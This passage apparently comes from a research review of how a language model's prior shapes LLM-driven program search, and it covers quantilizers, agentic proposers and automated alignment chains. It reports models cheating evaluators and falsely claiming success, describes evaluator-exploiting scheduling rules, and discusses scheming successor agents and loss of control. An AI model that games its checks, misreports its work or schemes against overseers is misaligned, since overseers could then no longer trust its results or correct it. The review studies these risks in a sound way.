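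The theorem requires all learners to have the same prior and to know how the sentences are generated. It also fails if the chain contains several languages that it can enter but never leave. Most importantly, learners must choose a language at random in proportion to their updated beliefs. Griffiths and Kalish found that if learners always choose the most probable language instead, the outcome also depends on how much information passes between generations.

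In the example above, learners who always choose the most probable language follow the sentence they hear, so in the long run they speak A half the time, despite its prior of 0.7. If sentences point to the right language only 60% of the time, one sentence can't outweigh the prior, and every learner speaks A.

### Tests on language models

The theorem can be used to measure a model's prior without access to its internal probabilities. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried this on GPT-4. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. Software then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each of several tasks.

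The resulting priors looked much like those that psychologists had obtained from people with the same method, though for some tasks Zhu and Griffiths could compare them only by eye. They also checked whether the priors helped predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about cause and effect. For causes that produce an effect, the typical error was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a prior that treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, GPT-4's priors predicted slightly worse than the uniform prior, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.26.

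In the coin-flip task, GPT-4 received the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. Software used the prediction to generate the next ten flips, and the process repeated. Strangely, the chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4's prior were that most coins are completely biased.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered another explanation. Suppose a model has no prior about coins and repeats the proportion it saw, so that three heads in ten becomes a prediction of 30 in 100. The next ten flips will vary by chance, and the model will repeat the new proportion. Eventually a round comes up all heads or all tails, and the chain cannot leave that state. The method then yields a "false prior" that the procedure itself created.

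This explanation can be tested, because where a chain ends depends on where it starts if it only repeats proportions, while a chain that follows the theorem ends in the same distribution from any reasonable start. For example, a repeating chain that starts from three heads in ten has a 30% chance of ending at all heads. Cui and Yu varied the start and found that GPT-4o-mini behaved like a repeating chain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gave answers centred on a fair coin from every start, and Llama-3.1-70B consistently leaned towards few heads. GPT-4o always ended near 100% heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero.

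On the lifespan task, every model tested converged to similar distributions regardless of the start. The same model can therefore pass the test on one task and fail it on another. All of these models date from 2024, and predicting one number is much simpler than rewriting a program. Still, anyone who infers a proposer's prior from a neutral chain should repeat the chain from different starting programs. If the endpoints differ, part of the apparent prior came from the program the user supplied.

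### Quantilizers keep the prior on purpose

So far the prior has been an obstacle to high scores or a source of unwanted traits. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed using it as a safeguard. She worried that a powerful optimizer would find the strange cases where a high-scoring action has a bad result. An action is less likely to be one of these cases if an ordinary, reasonably safe source would often suggest it.

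MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, the quantilizer. It needs a base distribution γ, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by score, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability in γ, and picks one of them at random in proportion to γ. At q = 1 it imitates γ, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer. A search loop could approximate a 0.01-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 programs and choosing one of the ten best at random.

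With q at 0.01, the unfamiliar candidate from the earlier example makes up a tenth of the top 1%, because its prior is 0.001, and the familiar candidate makes up the rest. The quantilizer therefore returns the better, unfamiliar program 10% of the time, while a maximizer with the same information would always return it.

In return for that loss of performance, a quantilizer guarantees that no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ. So the expected harm from anything the score leaves out is at most 1/q times the expected harm from following γ. If one in a million of the base distribution's programs would delete a company's backups, a 0.01-quantilizer picks such a program at most 1 time in 10,000, even if those programs score highest. Taylor proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

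The guarantee depends on how often the base distribution produces bad outputs. Suppose that programs that cheat the evaluator always get the highest scores. If a model writes them one time in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer returns a cheating program 1% of the time. If another model writes them one time in ten, they fill the top 1%, and the quantilizer returns one every time. The evaluator and the selection rule are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the proposer's values.

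*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) examines the other conditions the guarantee depends on. The guarantee covers hidden harms that the base distribution rarely causes, because people may leave some failures out of the score but should notice mistakes they often make themselves. If unmeasured effects could be hugely good as well as hugely bad, only pure imitation is safe, because a quantilizer might make rare, very good outcomes rarer. If the possible losses have a known limit, maximizing may be the better choice.

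Carey also notes that subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar actions from the score cannot replace the random choice, which is essential to the protection. A system that maximizes the penalized score will still tend to settle on a single action, and that action may do unlimited harm that the score does not measure.

Repetition weakens the guarantee. A 0.1-quantilizer can make any one choice up to ten times as likely, but over 100 linked choices it can make a particular sequence up to 10^100 times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilizers do badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but also assumes that costs are independent. Ordinary quantilizers are therefore poorly suited to a search loop with hundreds of rounds, each built on the last.

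A single round has a similar limit by default. The probability that a given program is the best of n independent draws is at most n times its prior probability, because the program has to appear among the draws. The 149 proposals in the propose-and-verify example could therefore raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most about one in 6,700. With the million samples of a FunSearch run, the limit would be 1, which rules nothing out.

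### Where real loops depart from the formula

The formula has one fixed prior, but most loops keep changing the prompt. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) models a proposer whose output depends on the programs it is shown, as in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and whose edits aim to improve them. The unfamiliar program with a prior of 0.001 might have a probability of 0.05 once a related program is in the prompt. The loop would then need 14 draws instead of 693 for an even chance of seeing it.

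Brandenberger and colleagues show how much this can matter in a model where each candidate is a number and its score is that number. New candidates come from a standard bell curve, and a mutation multiplies its parent by μ and adds random noise. If μ is below 1, mutations pull candidates towards zero, and the best score after n attempts grows only like √(log n). If μ is exactly 1, it can grow in proportion to n, and if μ is above 1, it can grow exponentially. For comparison, the best of a million independent draws from the bell curve is about 5.

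The formula can therefore badly underestimate how far a loop will move from the model's first proposals. The result still depends on the proposer, because the model also determines how each parent changes. Two models with the same p₀ could edit the same program in different directions and reach different results. For long runs, how a model revises programs may matter more than what it writes from scratch.

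Selection is also often greedier than the formula implies. Even SMCEvolve, which samples parents less greedily, reports the best program it found. Once a loop has sampled the unfamiliar candidate in the example, it will return that candidate at any β, and the 900-to-1 odds no longer matter. The prior then affects the result mainly through which candidates the loop finds before it stops. Choosing parents greedily makes the result depend more on luck, because an early success shapes every later prompt.

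Exact ties are rare when scores have many decimal places, but noisy scores produce near-ties. Suppose a loop tests 30 versions of a familiar rule and one version of an unfamiliar rule, all equally good, so that only measurement error separates their scores. A familiar version will get the top score 30 times out of 31. The software records a clear winner, but which type of rule won depended on how often the proposer wrote each type.

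## The view that a capable proposer is an agent and must be aligned

A proposer that only follows its habits writes equally good candidates in roughly fixed proportions. A more capable model can compare several candidates before submitting one and choose among them according to its aims. The third view of optimization loops holds that this makes the proposer an agent, a system that picks its actions for their expected effects, and that its aims therefore matter even when the evaluator works well.

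The argument runs as follows:

1. A capable proposer can work out what the evaluator measures and what it misses.
2. Many different candidates would get a high score.
3. The proposer considers some of them and chooses which to submit.
4. Its choice may serve the designers' intent, the score alone, or some other aim.
5. The score can be the same in each case, so it can't reveal which aim guided the choice.

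Imagine an evaluator for data-centre scheduling rules that replays a week of recorded jobs and measures idle capacity. By an oversight, jobs still waiting when the recording ends don't count against a rule. These three rules score equally well:

| Scheduling rule | Idle capacity in the test | Effect in real use | Aim it would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs every job within a day | 4% | Works as it did in the test | The designers' intent |
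| Postpones awkward jobs until the recording ends | 4% | Postponed jobs pile up | The score alone |
| Runs every job within a day, but favours one team | 4% | Other teams wait longer | Some other aim |

A proposer that aims only at the score may submit the second rule simply because it is easier to write.

A proposer usually has plenty of room for such choices. If a program has 20 places where two ways of writing a step score equally well, there are 2^20, or about a million, versions with the same score. Most of the differences will be harmless, but the argument requires only a few that people would care about if they noticed them.

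There is ample evidence that models sometimes pursue only the score. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks encourage cheating, so the rates on ordinary work should be lower. The tests provide little evidence about whether models have further aims of their own, which is the more speculative part of the argument.

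An agent fits the formula from the second view, because its submissions also follow some probability distribution p₀. The disagreement is about what predicts that distribution. Habits measured in one setting should carry over to similar ones, but an agent may submit different programs once it learns who will check them. Limits based on p₀ also protect less, because they don't help if the proposer aims for a harmful program and writes it half the time.

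### How this differs from mesa-optimization

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and co-authors described a related worry, mesa-optimization. The neural network that gradient descent finds may itself search for actions that achieve a goal, and that goal may differ from the training objective. For example, a network trained on mazes whose exits are always green might learn to head for green things, which works in those mazes but fails in one with a green wall.

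In that account, the outer search is gradient descent, which has no aims, and the danger lies in the model it produces. In an optimization loop, the outer search depends on an already trained model, the proposer. Even if the loop produces something without aims, such as a ten-line packing rule, the proposer's aims could still have determined what the rule contains.

The two problems can also occur together. If gradient descent gave a model an unintended goal, and someone then uses the model as a proposer, the goal can shape programs that run long after the model is switched off. Inspecting those programs may not expose the goal, because the scheduling rule that favours one team looks the same whether the proposer chose it because of that goal or by accident.

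### Turner's argument against searching for high ratings

The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued against designs in which one part of a system searches for plans that another part rates highly. Suppose the rater estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. The searcher's goal is then a high estimate, and producing diamonds is only one way to get it. A plan that misleads the rater works just as well and may work better, because a mistaken estimate can exceed the number of diamonds any plan could actually produce.

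More search makes the problem worse, because a larger sample of plans is more likely to include one that fools the rater. A searcher that can predict how the rater scores plans can write a misleading one directly. The designers can correct each mistake they find in the rater, but the searcher has a strong incentive to find the next one before they do.

Turner would prefer an agent that values diamonds themselves. It would still predict how its plans turn out, but it would have no reason to choose a plan that exploits errors in those predictions, since that plan would yield fewer diamonds. But nobody has a reliable way to give a model exactly the goal they intend.

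Optimization loops have much the same structure as the designs Turner criticizes, since they prompt the model for candidates with higher scores, but Turner's argument doesn't apply equally to all of them. When the evaluator is exact, as with a proof checker or the final score in a game of Go, a high rating and a good result are the same thing. Searching against an evaluator is also hard to avoid, because people run these loops when nobody has a good solution for the model to imitate.

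### Keeping the proposer short-sighted, separate and replaceable

Designers can respond by restricting the proposer so that less depends on its aims. For example, a short-sighted proposer writes one candidate per call, and neither its prompt nor its training rewards it for results in later rounds. It therefore gains nothing by submitting a worse rule now to steer the search later.

Separation, which the open agency model also relies on, means that the proposer doesn't carry out its own plans. The run's goals and memory are in files that people can read. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* makes a similar case for agents built around a language model. Such an agent stores its goals in plain language and plans from them, so people can predict it from its beliefs and desires, as they predict one another.

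Replacing the proposer during a run makes long schemes harder to carry out. If a scheme needs five consecutive edits from the same model, and the software picks at random between two unrelated models each round, that model has only a 1 in 32 chance of being picked for any given five consecutive rounds. This assumes the other model doesn't continue the scheme, which it might do inadvertently by copying patterns from the archive.

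None of these measures prevents a bad choice within a single submission. A short-sighted proposer can still pick the scheduling rule that postpones awkward jobs. Readable goals also don't reveal an aim that exists only in the model's weights, the numbers set by its training.

Short-sightedness may not last in a capable researcher either. Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that competent research requires at least some long-term goals, which create an incentive to merge or remove goals that apply only in certain contexts. For example, someone who ignores free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to change. Gillen adds that the incentive is stronger in some cases than others, and that it is unclear how hard such inconsistencies are to remove.

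The restrictions therefore suit a system like FunSearch, whose proposer fills in one function at a time. A coding agent that plans a week of training experiments has to give up small gains now for better information later. A strictly short-sighted agent would be worse at that job, so competition will push developers away from it.

### A chain of agents that align their successors

A proposer can do serious damage without any hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute ask what could go wrong if AI agents took over alignment research. They assume that the models don't scheme, or covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective.

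In the plan they examine, copies of Agent N work with people to align a more capable successor, Agent N+1. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimated probability is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. People start the chain with Agent 0, which they have confirmed is safe, and hand over more of the research at each step.

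The weak point is work that people can't check well. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear evaluation criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. On others, human judgement is systematically wrong, and training on human approval teaches an agent to repeat those mistakes. Capabilities research mostly avoids this problem because benchmarks give quick and fairly clear feedback. Alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves.

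Even tasks whose criteria seem clear involve such judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to present the results. In each case it chooses among candidates that look acceptable, as in the scheduling example.

Human researchers also make undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an agent's errors to be harder to spot, partly because training on human feedback removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some errors will also be unlike any that reviewers have learned to look for. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments that no human can follow.

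The errors are also likely to be correlated, because copies of one model share weights and training data. Suppose ten studies all find that Agent N+1 is safe. Each study would certainly find this if the agent were safe, and would find it half the time if the agent were scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent studies reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose the studies contain no calculation mistakes but all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, every study would find the agent safe even if it were scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%, roughly 90 times higher.

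In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light travels through an aether until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. An overconfident safety assessment may not be corrected in time, because developers could deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error. The risk also grows with each handover. If each handover had an independent 2% chance of a wrongly favourable assessment, a chain of 20 would contain at least one about a third of the time.

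Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-check work reliably before people depend on them for it. One way is to train them on related tasks that are easy to check and rely on the skill carrying over, but confirming that it has requires checking the hard task. The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise hard-to-check work, for instance by breaking it into smaller questions. Existing methods for combining the answers don't handle correlated evidence well.

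They therefore recommend experiments on problems with known answers. Researchers could give agents the notes from a finished project that is too recent to appear in the training data, and see whether the agents reach the right conclusions. They could also have one team hide errors in a set of papers and another try to find them with AI assistance. Until researchers measure error rates in such experiments, the claim that agents will do worse than people is supported only by plausible reasons and a few examples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are easy to catch.

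The paper broadens what "aligned" has to mean for optimization loops. A proposer with no hostile aims can still mislead its users if it learned in training to produce work that looks right.

### How much AI research AI now leads

These arguments matter more as models make more of the decisions in AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, so the estimate itself relies on a model's judgement.

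METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, provides an outside check in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration.

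Google DeepMind was more cautious in October 2026, reporting no significant acceleration in its own progress and saying that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because a person can contribute to a change that a model led. The lab's position has since shifted. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

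Anthropic has acknowledged the danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company's warning that rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them."

### What the view predicts

If this view is right, switching to a better-aligned proposer should change which high-scoring candidates a loop finds, even with the same evaluator. The first view gives no reason to expect that. On the second view, results would also differ between models, but the cause would be how often each model writes a given kind of program. To isolate the effect of aims, researchers would need two versions of one model that write similar programs on ordinary tasks but were trained to treat flawed tests differently.

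They could run each version 100 times on the scheduling problem and then replay the winning rules on a longer recording. Suppose all 200 winners leave about 4% of capacity idle in the original test, but the longer recording shows that 30 rules from one version postpone awkward jobs, compared with 10 from the other. The difference of 20 percentage points is about 3.7 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

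The researchers could then repeat the experiment with the evaluator's source code in the prompt, so that the proposer can see the oversight. A version that aims at the score should exploit it more often than before, and a version that aims at a well-run data centre should exploit it less often. A fixed habit of writing certain programs would not explain why the two versions responded to the same information in opposite ways.

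## Does selection remove the proposer's prior?

If the evaluator determines the outcome, the results of a long enough search should show little influence from the proposer. On the reweighted-prior view, the proposer's habits should persist among programs with equal scores. Program search is a good way to test these predictions because researchers can run the same evaluator on thousands of programs and then read the code.

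### Rewriting programs without a score

Gurkan and colleagues ran their neutral chains, each with 300 unscored rewrites, in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. A program can test whether the square ahead of the agent, to its left or to its right is empty or holds a wall, a hazard or a resource. It can make the agent move forward, turn or do nothing, and it combines these tests and actions with conditions, loops and sequences.

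At each step, a model received one program, the rules of the language and an instruction to change the program. Any valid reply became the program for the next step, whether or not it was useful.

Gurkan and colleagues counted the distinct programs and distinct structures in each chain. They identified a program's structure by replacing every specific test, direction, action and logical operator with a placeholder. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same structure as "if there is a hazard to the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right".

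The main experiment ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, 300 rewrites produced fewer than 20 different structures, and the median was about 10. Classical random mutation from the same starting programs produced about 143 per chain. Most of the variation in the model's chains came from swapping details, such as left for right, inside a few recurring templates. Some chains ended up alternating between the same two programs.

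The wording of the instruction made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues repeated four of the instructions 30 times each from one starting program, with these averages:

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
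| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

With the "exploratory" instruction, the same model explored about as widely as random mutation, so the narrowness comes from the model and the instruction together. The gap between the model and random mutation may also exist partly because many of the 50 instructions asked for small changes, while random mutation can replace a whole branch of a program.

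The effect of an instruction's wording is hard to predict, though. From the smallest starting program, an instruction to make "a change to the existing structure" led to 28 distinct programs, and an instruction to make "structural changes" led to 124.

Gurkan and colleagues then gave the same four instructions to seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one structure in a chain. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures, more than random mutation usually produces. The models ranked in roughly the same order under every instruction. The two models that ran both with and without reasoning explored more widely with it.

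This comparison used only one chain per model and instruction, so it is weak evidence of how any two models rank. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 1 to 225, because repeated chains with Gemini gave similar results. Some models also needed many corrections before they wrote a valid program, and Gurkan and colleagues note that the corrections may have added variety.

The study has two broader limits. Its grid language is tiny and unfamiliar to the models, which may vary their code more in languages they have seen often. The study also compares programs only by structure, and two programs with the same structure can behave very differently.

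### What a neutral chain can't show

Every valid rewrite survives in a neutral chain, so if the chain keeps returning to one structure, the evaluator can't be the cause. But real loops discard most rewrites, and they usually show the model several earlier programs with their scores. In the neutral chains, the model saw only the current program, so it couldn't detect that it was repeating itself.

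Selection could break the pattern by keeping a rare structural change that scores well, but only if the model proposes it. Suppose that one new structure in 20 beats the current best program, and that a model in a loop introduces new structures at the rates in the table. Over 100 rewrites with the same selection rule, the loop would have about a 90% chance of finding a better structure with the "exploratory" instruction and about a 1% chance with the "small mutation" instruction.

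Other evidence suggests that models vary their programs more in ordinary programming. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write C++ programs for optimization contests, with test results in the prompt. When the model started from the best program so far, its next program used a different family of algorithm 66% of the time, rising to 86% when the prompt asked for a substantially different algorithm. A judge sorted the programs into families, so the figures are approximate, but a chain stuck on one template would change families far less often.

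Gurkan and colleagues leave open how selection interacts with the proposer's prior. They mention one earlier study, Digital Red Queen, in which programs evolved by competing against each other and converged in behaviour while their code stayed varied. Counting structures alone could therefore miss important convergence in behaviour, so a study of loops with selection needs to measure behaviour too.

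### Fifteen proposers in the same loop

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 models through the same search with selection. The eight tasks covered delivery routes, prompts, equations and bin packing, with two versions of each. For each task, every model started with the same population of candidates. The software drew parents from the top 20% by score, the model wrote up to ten new candidates, and the software kept only the best of the old and new candidates. Each run lasted 30 generations, and each model did every task twice.

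On bin packing, the models had similar scores after the first generation, between 31.7 and 33.2 on a scale set for each task. By the end, scores ranged from 41.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 92.0 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. GPT-4o, a stronger model in general, reached 75.4. The rescaled scores don't show how many bins these gaps represent, and with two runs per task, chance could explain much of the difference. Still, selection did not bring the models to the same result within 30 generations, even though the evaluator, selection rule and starting population were identical.

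General ability explains only part of this. Zhang and colleagues found that how well a model did when it answered the task directly, without a search, accounted for about 10% of the variation in final scores. Novelty, measured as a candidate's distance from the nearest earlier one, accounted for about 0.1%. The share of generations that produced a new best score accounted for about 20%.

The last figure is less informative than it looks, because a run with many new best scores tends to end with a good one. A more useful measure is the local refinement rate, which is how often a new candidate beats the parents in its prompt. Direct ability and the average size of the model's edits together explained 20% of the variation, and adding the refinement rate raised this to 37%. Adding it also removed the apparent harm from large edits, which suggests that they did badly because they seldom improved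 on their parents.

Zhang and colleagues also tested this by pairing a good refiner with a poor one of similar direct ability and letting the poor one write a growing share of the candidates. As that share grew, results worsened steadily on 60-city routes and bin packing. They also worsened on prompts, but less consistently. The two models differ in other ways too, so the test doesn't prove that the difference in refinement caused the decline.

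Novelty made a new best score more likely while the population stayed clustered around similar candidates, but not when the candidates were widely scattered. The most successful models made frequent small improvements to candidates that already worked.

The habit of staying close to the current program, seen in the neutral chains, may raise the score in a loop, even though it seems like a defect when the aim is to explore. If so, selection favours the habit instead of removing it, and the final program depends more on which structure happened to work first. The two studies don't establish this, because they used different models and measures. For bin packing and equations, Zhang and colleagues measured novelty by what a program does, while Gurkan and colleagues looked at how it is written.

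*Relay, Don't Route* (2026), a study of how to combine cheap and expensive models in one search, points out that each proposal changes the population that later model calls start from. The first model's preferences can therefore affect the result even after another model takes over.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, saw searches get stuck in this way. In ten runs on an equation-discovery problem, a search that didn't find a good equation quickly was unlikely to find one later. They suspect that the record of failed attempts in the prompt leads the model to suggest similar ones. Chance also matters a lot on this problem. The worst of ten OpenEvolve runs ended with an error about 1,200 times as large as the best run's.

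### How much evolution adds to plain sampling

Another way to test for the prior's influence is to remove most of the selection and see how much worse the result gets. If independent samples from a model do nearly as well as an evolutionary search, the model's prior already made a program like the winning one easy to find by sampling.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling asks the model for many programs without showing it any earlier ones. Sequential sampling shows it a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. Both methods use the score only at the end, to pick the best program.

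Each method had $20 to spend on each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest tasks, each with a limit of 50 programs.

The comparison on mathematical problems has two weaknesses. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost. The proposers also differed slightly, since the simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro while ShinkaEvolve mixed it with cheaper Gemini models.

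Plain sampling doesn't always come close to the best known result. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Both simple methods found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, while AlphaEvolve found one of 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. A model may need many rounds of improvement to get that far from its first ideas.

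People's choices before the search often mattered more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, every method improved the earlier bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times larger.

Hints in the prompt had a similar effect. All three runs with ShinkaEvolve's standard circle-packing prompt, which contains expert advice, reached the best published ShinkaEvolve result, compared with one of three runs with a prompt that gave little more than the problem. If only one system in a comparison gets such advice, readers could easily credit its search method for gains that came from knowledge people supplied.

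These results fit the reweighted-prior view fairly well. When independent sampling scores as well as evolution, the rounds of selection have not found anything better than what the model would have written without them. The results don't show whether another model would have written a different program with the same score.

### How the budget changes the winner

Evolution sometimes does better than plain sampling. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Each method could submit 64 proposals, all from Claude Haiku 4.5. Evolution kept finding better programs throughout, while plain sampling improved little after the first few draws.

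Whether such a comparison is fair depends on how the budget is measured. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution or Illusion?* that changing the budget can reverse the ranking even between two evolutionary methods. They compared OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks, always with GPT-5 mini as the proposer. OpenEvolve keeps an archive split into islands, EvoX also evolves its own rule for choosing parents, and AdaEvolve adapts its strategy during the search.

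For each method and task, they ran 40 independent searches of 200 iterations. They could then calculate the expected best score for any number of runs stopped at any point, without running anything again. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, the order reversed as the number of runs grew:

| Method | Expected score from one run | Best score from 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
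| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

The scores are in thousandths, and higher is better. EvoX ranks last with one run and first with 40, because its results vary more, which raises the best score over many runs. Papers in this field usually report one run, and sometimes up to three. With so few runs, a comparison between proposers could likewise show an advantage for one model that would disappear or reverse with more runs.

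More iterations didn't always help either. On a task about scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve did best when its runs stopped after 40 iterations. The remaining 160 iterations would have been better used for new runs.

The same task shows why the winning program needs inspection. AdaEvolve's best result scored 21,277, compared with 4,386 for EvoX, but the program behind it scheduled only three of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator didn't detect the omission. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended this way. At that rate, the exploit would have a 5% chance of appearing in a single run and about a 15% chance of appearing in at least one of three runs.

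### Counting tokens instead of programs

The number of proposals is a poor basis for comparing evolutionary search with independent sampling, because an evolutionary proposal uses more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Its prompt contains the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during the search, while an independent sample needs only the task description. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, used the logs of 600 runs to count the tokens. An evolutionary proposal used between about 16,000 and 39,000, and an independent sample used between about 4,000 and 6,000.

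On average, evolution uses 27,000 tokens per proposal and plain sampling uses 5,000 per sample. Evolution therefore gets more than five times as much compute when both submit the same number of programs. With 2.7 million tokens, evolution can make 100 proposals and plain sampling can draw 540 samples.

Oved and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of tokens and removed programs that exploited the evaluator. With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of 15 combinations of task and method, and sampling came out slightly ahead in one. Evolution won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

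They then ran some of the tasks with other models. The table shows the best evolutionary score divided by the best score from sampling the same model, with the range across the three search methods.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not run |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not run |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | not run | 1.53–1.59 |
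| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | not run | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM, a scheduler for serving language models | 1.00 | not run | 1.06–1.15 |

The first two rows suggest that the task determines how much evolution helps. The last three show that the benefit also depends on the proposer. On those tasks, evolution improved on sampling by an average of 2% with GPT-5 mini and 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

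The difference may arise because Gemini is better at improving an existing program, or because its independent samples are worse, which would make the same final score look like a bigger gain. The ratios alone can't separate these explanations. In either case, the search's contribution depends on the model, so a gain measured with one proposer may not carry over to another.

The comparison also somewhat disadvantages evolution, because it stops at the budget where Oved and colleagues ran out of independent samples, while the evolutionary scores were still rising. With more tokens, evolution's lead would probably grow.

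"Evolution" also combines several components, which Xu and colleagues tried to separate. They gave each method 600,000 tokens on each of 40 contest problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Independent sampling tested 96 programs per problem and scored 1,426 points on average. Their version of ShinkaEvolve tested only 27 programs per problem, because material from its archive used up tokens in every prompt, and it scored 1,402.

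The best method used no archive. It wrote a program from the problem statement, revised it for up to six turns using the test results, and then started over. It tested 54 programs per problem and scored 1,560. Its advantage over both other methods is statistically clear, which suggests that test results help a model improve a program, but that a large archive hurts more than it helps at this budget.

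The gaps were smaller with other models on the same problems. With GPT-5.2, the method without an archive beat independent sampling by 78 points, and with Gemini 3 Flash, all five methods that Xu and colleagues tried finished within 42 points of each other.

### What selection overrides

Selection can take a loop beyond the model's first answer. The clearest evidence comes from tasks where the prior can't contain the answer. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, ran 1,750 searches on prompts and short programs, and left essential rules out of most of the starting versions. In one task, the model had to send customer messages to six queues whose names appeared only in the feedback on wrong answers.

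In half of the searches' main conditions, each proposal edited the best version so far. In the others, each proposal edited the starting version, although the model still saw feedback. Building on the best version raised accuracy on new cases by an average of 24 percentage points with GPT-4.1 mini, and by 22 points with Claude Haiku 5.5 on a smaller set of tasks. Using the larger GPT-4.1 as the proposer gave no clear improvement on the three tasks where Yang and Shi tried it.

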